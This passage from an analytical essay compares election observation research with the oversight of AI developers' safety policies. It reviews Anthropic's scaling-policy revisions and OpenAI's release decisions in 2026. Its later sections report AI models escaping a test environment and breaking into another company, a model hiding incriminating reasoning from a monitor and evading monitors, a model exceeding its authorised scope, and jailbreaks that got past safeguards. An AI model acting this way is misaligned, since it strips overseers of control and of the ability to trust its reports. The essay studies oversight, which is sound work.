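The visits were not strictly random. Observers reached 70% of stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only 26% in the Shirak region, and Hyde had no earlier results by polling station to check whether voters at the visited stations already liked Kocharian less. After she allowed for differences between urban and other areas and for closeness to Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory Kocharian came from, the gap was still at least 5.5 points. The staff used the same method to assign visits in the runoff, and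 those visits had no detectable relation to how each station had voted in the first round. It therefore seems unlikely that the observers happened to visit stations where Kocharian was already unpopular.

Vote share is also an indirect measure of fraud. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* notes that the Armenian gap might be an indirect effect of the observers' presence rather than a result of irregularities. Hyde found a possible effect of this kind in Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff, where few people expected blatant fraud. The Carter Center, an American election-monitoring organisation, let her assign most of its teams at random. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, received about 6.5% more votes in the villages on the observers' lists, although the teams reached fewer than a quarter of those villages. Her opponent's vote did not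 change significantly. Hyde's best guess was that officials who expected observers to return kept the polls open for the full legal hours, which gave Megawati's less eager supporters time to vote.

Armenian officials may also have moved some of the fraud from visited stations to unvisited ones. If Kocharian lost 3.4 points where observers went and gained 2.4 points everywhere else, the gap would still be 5.8 points, but his national total would be about the same as without any observers. The secrecy of the lists made it harder to shift fraud this way on election day, but comparing visited and unvisited stations cannot rule it out.

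Deterrence was partial even on the most favourable reading. OSCE observers in Armenia saw significant irregularities in more than 10% of the stations they visited, and after the runoff ODIHR, the OSCE's election office, issued a statement citing numerous confirmed cases of ballot-box stuffing. *The Effect of Election Observation*, a later natural experiment on Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, also found that observers had immediate and lasting effects on how political actors behaved. *Electoral observation missions promote competitive elections in autocracies* (Roussias 2018) recommends concentrating missions in autocratic regimes, where they are more likely to make a tangible difference.

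Hyde could measure deterrence because Armenia's election commission published results for every polling station, including those that no observer visited. To do the same at an AI developer, an assessor might inspect a random half of the research teams without notice and later compare how often the two halves broke the company's safety rules. The assessor would need records from the teams it did not inspect, and it would have to choose which teams to visit itself, as the OSCE's staff chose the polling stations.

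### How cheating moves

A government that can no longer safely stuff ballot boxes can, for example, hold an honest vote and falsify the totals afterwards. Before the Philippine election of 1986, a domestic monitoring group called NAMFREL expected President Ferdinand Marcos to do this and planned to record the count at every polling station. Staff from the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation, suggested using a random sample of stations instead, which gives a reliable estimate of the result before the official one appears. This method helped show that Marcos had lost.

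Hyde describes the years since as an arms race. Observers began to arrive months before the vote, monitor media coverage and audit voter registers. Each improvement made one kind of manipulation riskier and gave governments a reason to use another, often further from election day, when observers find it harder to detect manipulation and prove that it affected the result.

In *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012), Simpser and Donno argued that the new methods of manipulation can do more damage than the old ones. They studied 944 elections between 1990 and 2007. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, they found that the rule of law, public administration and media freedom declined after high-quality monitoring. A ruler who wins in advance by controlling judges, officials and broadcasters weakens institutions that people need all year round, whereas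 ballot stuffing corrupts one election. One example is Armenia, where the OSCE condemned the 2003 elections and the government relied more on pre-election manipulation the next time.

The evidence of this wider harm is weaker than Hyde's evidence of deterrence because it comes from comparing countries, and serious monitors may have been drawn to elections held by rulers who were already tightening their control. There is more direct evidence that cheating shifted to other methods. The *2012 Parliamentary Election Report* on Armenia found that multiple and fictitious voting had replaced ballot stuffing as the main way to inflate turnout, and that bribery and intimidation outside polling stations had increased to make up for the reduction in fraud inside them. The report also found significantly less fraud where foreign observers were present, so deterrence and displacement occurred in the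 same election.

Monitoring can still be worthwhile when some of the cheating moves elsewhere. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2012), Simpser and Donno thought that election-day observers at least keep rulers from returning to ballot stuffing. But in a paper quoted by Good Authority, Hyde and Emily Beaulieu concluded that international monitors make opposition boycotts more likely, because opposition parties have the most to lose from an election that is manipulated but still certified.

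Displacement could happen at an AI developer without deceit. If assessors examined models only shortly before public release, managers might take more care over releases and less over how staff used the models internally beforehand. If assessors looked only at tests for biological weapons, the company might move its best people to those tests. The audit reports would improve every year without showing what had happened in the areas assessors did not examine. To counter this, assessors could change what they examine from one audit to the next without telling the developer in advance.

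### Friendly observers

A government can also choose who observes it. Forty-three international groups attended Georgia's 2008 election, according to Duke Today (2012), and the field had no uniform standards. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-controlled organisation of former Soviet republics, has a reputation for praising blatantly fraudulent elections that the OSCE condemns. In 2003 a Russian non-governmental organisation with the same name as the Commonwealth's monitoring arm appeared and began to issue virtually identical reports. Hyde suspects it was meant to let governments claim two independent endorsements.

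In 2017 Debre and Morgenbesser called such organisations "shadow" observation groups and described their use as mock compliance. The regime satisfies the expectation that outsiders will observe its election, but replaces both the usual observers and the standard they apply. This is close to means–ends decoupling, except that the government intends the gap. They studied Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt. In rankings they cite, the Cambodian and Zimbabwean elections were the fifth and sixth worst of 73 held in the same year, and Egypt's was the thirteenth worst of 127 the year after. Morgenbesser's *Casting a shadow of doubt on international election monitoring norms* lists other countries where these groups have worked, including Rwanda, Belarus and Venezuela.

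A friendly verdict can help a ruler even if some people don't believe it. *Who Invites Whom* (Daxecker and Schneider) argues that inviting a mix of critical and friendly groups produces disagreement and improves the odds of at least one favourable report. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) studied 115 countries that were not liberal democracies between 1990 and 2012. It found that conflicting verdicts made people less certain whether misconduct had occurred and whether the observers were reliable. Protests and other challenges to the result were also weaker when verdicts conflicted. Leaders can add to the doubt themselves. According to *Blaming the Refs*, governments accused of misconduct often attack the observers' credibility and motives while citing assessments from friendlier missions.

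Approval from a friendly observer group does not always protect a government. In 2002 the Organization of African Unity called Zimbabwe's presidential election "transparent, credible, free and fair", but the Commonwealth suspended the country for a year and several governments imposed sanctions or cut aid. Hyde cites an estimate that Zimbabwe lost $4 billion in development aid in the following year. Donors could tell the observer groups apart and did not rely on the friendly group's assessment.

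An assessor's history is one way to judge its independence. Hyde counted an election observer group as critical only if it had a reputation for regularly condemning manipulation. When she instead counted any group that had condemned at least one election, many more qualified after 1995, so a single harsh report is not much evidence of independence. A useful record for an AI assessor would cover every developer it has examined. A developer's choice between assessors would also deserve attention, even if someone else paid the assessors.

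### Why serious observers hold back

Observer groups with good reputations also approve bad elections. Judith Kelley called this puzzling in *D-Minus Elections* (2009), because observers' influence depends largely on their credibility. In *Election observers and their biases* (2010), she suggested that good intentions are sometimes to blame.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Election Monitoring* cites two episodes in Kenya as evidence that political and financial considerations can lead monitors to withhold clear criticism. After the 1992 election the International Republican Institute, an American group, issued a critical report and then a statement that called the process a significant step towards genuine democracy. After the 2007 election the institute wanted to publish its own estimate of the result, but the American embassy in Kenya did not like the numbers. The pressure in 2007 came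 from the observers' own government rather than Kenya's.

Observers may also fear that a harsh report will get people killed. Ursula Daxecker studied 189 African elections held between 1997 and 2009 and found that fraudulent elections were more likely to lead to violence when international observers had monitored them, according to a summary by The Society Pages. In *Double standards*, Dodsworth (2018) examined three possible reasons for observers' reluctance to allege fraud in sub-Saharan Africa: fear of provoking violence, a bias towards rewarding progress, and a wish to protect strategic partners. Past allegations and higher foreign aid, among other factors, made allegations more likely, but these factors did not explain why observers treated the region differently from others.

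An AI assessor could have similar reasons to hold back criticism. It might want to reward a developer for being more open than its rivals, or worry that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting assessors. Its detailed findings could be accurate while its overall verdict was too kind, so the two are best read separately. Requiring assessors to state in advance what they would count as a failure would also help. Observers in Africa in the early 1990s had no such rule and called so many flawed elections "a step in the right direction" that scholars complained the phrase was worn out.

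## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

A developer, like an assessor, can state in advance what it would count as a failure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar safety frameworks. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Every version is public and dated, so outsiders can see what the company promised and when that changed.

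### How the early policy worked

When a model passed one of the early policy's thresholds, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, was for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It required protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about models at those levels.

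Anthropic backed these levels with a strict pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If tests showed a model had passed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop. But Anthropic itself ran the tests, interpreted the results and judged the safeguards.

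Anthropic admitted small breaches of the policy when it made the first major revision in October 2024. It reported in its public log of updates that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk from both lapses to be minimal. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. The reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin reliably, but both changes relaxed rules that Anthropic had failed to meet.

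### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's activation of the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is the decision that the policy most plausibly changed. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic had not established that its models were over the threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because its tests could no longer show that the risk was low.

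The best evidence that the policy was the cause is a plan Anthropic published in October 2024, before the decision. It described the safeguards the company was building to meet ASL-3, including classifiers that would screen requests and answers in real time. The plan was non-binding, but it shows that staff were working towards the policy's standard seven months before the company activated it. Anthropic has since said that it developed the classifiers to comply. Legal pressure does not explain the timing well, because California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, did not pass until later in 2025.

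Commercial pressure is harder to rule out. A company that sells to large businesses has commercial reasons to keep its chatbot from helping a terrorist, and Anthropic's motives are known only from its own account. Other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy, but they may have acted for reasons that every developer shared, in which case Anthropic might have built its classifiers without the policy. Anthropic also said it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, so the episode does not show what it would have done if the safeguards had been expensive.

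The safeguards also did not cover all use of the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' exchanges with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. This looks like policy–practice decoupling, and it lasted for most of the first year that ASL-3 was in force.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge

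Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The demand for a strong argument that a model is safe now falls mostly under those recommendations.

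Anthropic replaced the pledge mainly with promises to publish documents. It would keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap for its safety work, whose contents it described as public goals rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it would publish a risk report, including its view on whether the models' benefits justified the risk. The policy required outside experts to review a risk report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and left out information readers needed to judge the risk. Anthropic also sought reviews that the policy did not yet require, including one by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models.

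The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic added that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that no company might be able to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

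The competition argument is persuasive if a more reckless rival is close behind and would not slow down if Anthropic did. But it supports making the promise conditional more than it supports dropping it. Anthropic could have pledged to pause unless it could show that such a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model, which would have put the burden of proof on the company. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might give up key commitments if its rivals did not keep similar ones.

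The remaining promises reverse the burden of proof, because they require Anthropic to delay only when it has evidence about its competitors. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay if necessary to match their safeguards. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless or secretive competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not commit to it.

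Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development can go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the risk that rivals would pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the report. This requirement gives the trust real power, but only over reports that rely on that argument.

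### Redefining automated research

One threshold now affects several of Anthropic's other promises. It concerns AI systems that can automate AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Crossing it is what makes a model "highly capable", so it also determines when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted report and when its promises to delay can apply. The company has reworded it repeatedly:

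| Version | When a model would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective computing power. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but "progress" means overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. |
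| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or overall AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way likely to lead to still faster progress. |

An example in version 3.4 shows that the April change adopted the more demanding of two possible readings. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of such progress in one, which is a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI doubled the pace of improvement in methods while computing power grew as before, the factor would be only 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half times the normal rate of progress. Methods would have to improve three times as fast as usual to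 reach 81.

The July change dealt with a different case. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend might simply continue. It wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors at an increasing pace, and it admitted that this had proved difficult to define. The reasoning is coherent, but it also means that AI could take over a large part of the company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as it could not replace all the researchers and overall progress did not double.

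Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The February text covered models that could "significantly help" teams, such as moderately resourced groups with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But the model must now be able to replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, so substantial help short of that no longer counts.

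### Revisions made close to a threshold

Outsiders have more reason to be suspicious when a company revises a rule with a model close to the threshold than when it does so long before the rule applies, because by then it can see which models the change will favour and what the old wording would require. Such a revision may still be an improvement, since people often notice ambiguities in a rule only when they try to apply it. Anthropic said from the beginning that it would revise its policy, but that general warning did not give notice of any particular change.

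The company presented version 3.0 as a restructuring carried out before it reached the higher safety levels. But it was already close to the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which concerned automating entry-level research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Version 3.0 did not include the threshold. In Anthropic's favour, it had already responded to the uncertainty by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which was much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

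An earlier revision came even closer to the time when the rule applied. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed the requirement that its security withstand theft by sophisticated insiders, just as it would have had to meet it. The old text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

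The latest wording of the research threshold took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of a week later. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that in the report the company saw signs that AI was accelerating research and development. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Shortly before the rewording, Anthropic had written in the system card for its model Mythos 5 that the model was well below its human engineers at AI research. If these estimates are right, the old wording would probably not have forced a different conclusion in August. However, Anthropic made the estimates itself, and the change will matter more as its models improve.

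### Whether a promise its author can rewrite binds anyone

Critics regard version 3.0 as a broken promise. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) accuses Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" the policy's central safeguard and quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

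Anthropic published its reasons on the day the new version took effect and acknowledged the change in the policy itself, so "quietly" is not quite fair. But in the announcement, Anthropic refers to "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never says outright that it has dropped the pledge.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, written after the August risk report, Mowshowitz predicts more generally that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short of a threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they do so too readily, especially when a decision is pending, and should sometimes keep to a rule they have come to think mistaken. He also praises Anthropic for disclosing alarming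 facts that it could have kept to itself.

Anthropic argues that the alternative was worse. It could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This would have been means–ends decoupling, and outsiders would have found it harder to detect than an open retreat. The argument justifies candour about what the company cannot do, but it does not explain why Anthropic also had to give up its promises about when it would delay a model, since a company can keep those promises without anyone's help.

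There is some evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for a principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the American government's use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of Defense classified the company as a "supply chain risk". But the dispute concerned limits on what customers may do with Claude, and the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to resist. Just Security adds that the American military had already used Anthropic's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

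Anthropic has also decided not to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It is unclear whether safety was the reason. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too specialised in internal work to release, or that Anthropic may fear that releasing it would cause harm or help rivals advance. According to Axios, the company is not slowing development broadly.

A company that can rewrite its own promise is still somewhat bound by it, because rewriting it has consequences. At Anthropic, the board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust, critics will compare the texts, and staff who joined because of the promise may leave. If these consequences were as bad for a company as losing $200 million, it would keep the promise when the required safeguards cost $50 million and rewrite it when they cost $2 billion. These figures are invented, but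 Anthropic's conduct fits the pattern. The company met ASL-3, which it could afford, and dropped the pledge before it reached levels that it thought might be impossible to meet alone. The policy therefore had some force, but it was weakest at the higher levels, where the public would need it most.

Anthropic could make its policy harder to weaken. The chief executive currently helps decide whether a model goes ahead and also helps propose changes to the policy, and the company can publish a change on the day it takes effect. A rule that no weakening could apply for six months, or to any model already in training, would prevent the company from changing a threshold to suit a particular model and give employees and regulators time to object.

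### What the roadmap archive shows

Anthropic keeps its past roadmap goals in a public archive. It has promised to avoid lowering a goal simply because it cannot meet it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that the company said falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. An outsider can compare an old goal with its replacement to see whether Anthropic has made it easier, but the comparison won't show whether Anthropic did so because it could not meet the old one.

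The roadmap's entry for 2 April 2026 marks two goals as complete. One was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security. Less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic counted this goal as complete because it had selected two projects and begun work on them. It then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for each project. Outsiders can confirm the dates and the new wording, but starting a project is a modest achievement, and the entry does not show that security has improved.

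The second goal was an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve the company's safeguards. Anthropic says staff finished it and sent it to the leadership on 29 March. Outsiders cannot read the report, so they cannot confirm that it exists or judge its quality. Anthropic also promised to publish a related goal within six weeks, by 10 May, or announce that it would not. The roadmap has a further entry on data retention dated 5 May. The promise was small and did not oblige Anthropic to adopt a new goal, but outsiders could check whether the company had responded on time.

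## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in three release decisions

Anthropic's archive lets outsiders check small promises about documents. Promises about releasing dangerous models matter more, and three decisions OpenAI made in 2026 help show whether it keeps them. It released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-6 Astra in September, after classing both as dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and that incident, as well as OpenAI's safety framework, could explain the two later decisions.

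### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its version of April 2025, covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without a human |
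| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Without human help, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and writes working exploits, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

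A High model needs suitable security during development and, for biological and cyber risks, safeguards against misuse before its release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. It promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

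OpenAI makes these judgements itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and its safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders test a model only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI therefore needs evidence about a rival before it can relax its requirements, whereas Anthropic's current policy requires such evidence before the company's promises to delay apply.

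Another passage makes the clause less strict than it looks. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the decision, so a careless rival could lower the standard without OpenAI invoking the clause.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

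GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, it was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not sure the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, because the model was the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests.

The classification led OpenAI to add safeguards against misuse. It screened conversations for dangerous hacking requests and made frequent users of the riskier functions verify their identity. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework mentions this kind of trusted access programme as one possible safeguard.

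OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite bad results from testers. Testers who attacked the screening system found six jailbreaks, or ways of getting past the safeguards, that worked on every request in a test set. OpenAI decided that these were "not blocking" and that it would fix them later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built another jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests within 200 tries each. OpenAI argued that it could still detect and ban people who used a jailbreak.

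The dispute was about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, in this case while staff are using it inside the company. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI was monitoring internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

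Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its commitment. According to the group, High cyber capability alone triggers the requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the text was clear.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had put this explanation in the system card and promised to make the wording clearer in future versions.

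OpenAI's reading has some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's description of the risk, beside the requirement, but not in the requirement itself. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, read the requirement much as the critics later did, but qualified that reading with "probably".

The critics still have the better argument, because the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Low autonomy therefore looks like a way to meet the requirement, with evidence for the advisory group to review, and not a reason to skip it. The practical difference may have been small, since OpenAI told Nolan that the advisory group had agreed the model lacked this autonomy. But the company also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range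 autonomy and relied on substitutes. American government testers had seen the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis, which is some evidence of autonomy but not proof.

No court, regulator or other independent body has publicly ruled on the dispute. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project's side, points out that no independent body exists to settle such questions before a model ships. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and published its interpretation on launch day. The framework best explains the safeguards against misuse, but it seems to have changed little about how OpenAI handled misalignment. The press covered the accusation after the launch, and OpenAI did not report changing its plans because of the government tests.

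Google had a different kind of dispute that month, over whether an update needed new tests. Google's safety framework commits it to evaluate updates that bring "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which looks like a material increase. Gallagher reports that Google first said its existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added that it had also run extra evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on a new model. Google may have kept its commitment if it ran adequate tests before the launch, but outsiders have only its word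 for that, whereas OpenAI had published the interpretation its critics disputed.

### The July break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Outside assessors later investigated the attack.

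OpenAI had classed GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Several experts quoted in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) thought the attack showed that its models were already Critical, in which case the framework would have required a halt. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the definition but saw room for dispute, because it mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and the July attack might not have included the most severe kind. That condition applies only to the first half of the definition. Under the second half, a model also counts as Critical if it is given a general goal and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, though OpenAI could have questioned whether the attack was new or the target well defended. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this, and in August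 it said it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High.

The attack also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the July models reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. Even as the critics read it, the requirement might not have covered the July attack, because a test may not count as "large-scale internal deployment". But OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools, a gap that stronger internal safeguards in February might have closed.

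### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had not taken part in the July attack, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

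The timing helps to separate the effects of the framework from those of the break-in. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack and said in its September account that it did so to make its training systems more secure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, gives both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It links the classification specifically to OpenAI's requirement, after 7 August, for monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not just during training and tests. The limits on Astra's cyber functions also fit the framework better than they fit the break-in, because they protect against malicious customers, and the July attack did not involve any.

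The break-in therefore best explains the pause in training, and the framework best explains the wider monitoring and the restricted release. This conclusion rests on OpenAI's own account, and the company has an interest in showing that its framework works. The two causes also overlap, since staff who had just dealt with a real attack were probably more willing to act on worrying test results.

There is less evidence that the press or the government changed the outcome. OpenAI itself gave the August news to Axios. The experts' complaints in July may have made it awkward for OpenAI to classify an even stronger model as only High, but nothing the company has published confirms this. Its August announcement mentions government agencies only as testers.

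The classification is evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI to some degree, because a company usually has reasons to avoid one. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, describing an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under that policy. OpenAI accepted delays and considerable costs. By its own estimate, the monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Calling a model Critical also advertises how capable it is, but a company that only wanted the publicity could have spent less on safeguards.

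It is less clear that OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But the framework requires a halt, and some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new security rules. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not apply until it had established that Astra was Critical. On that reading, the halt never took effect, because OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical in the same announcement in which it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. In February, however, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that it was.

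OpenAI also seems not to have updated the framework before it had a Critical model, though it had expected to. On 19 August eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing a new version, and in September OpenAI judged Astra by the April 2025 definition. OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical safeguards, so outsiders had nothing to compare Astra's safeguards with.

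Some of OpenAI's results were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the July attack, with cyber safeguards switched off, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But one of the safeguards is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway. Because the company had never said how reliable the monitoring had to be, outsiders cannot tell whether that result should have stopped the release.

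### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

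This is the clearest change of plan of the three, because OpenAI was considering a release and dropped it after an adverse result. It is encouraging that the company responded to its own staff's tests, but this does not show that it would have responded to an outside assessor with the same finding.

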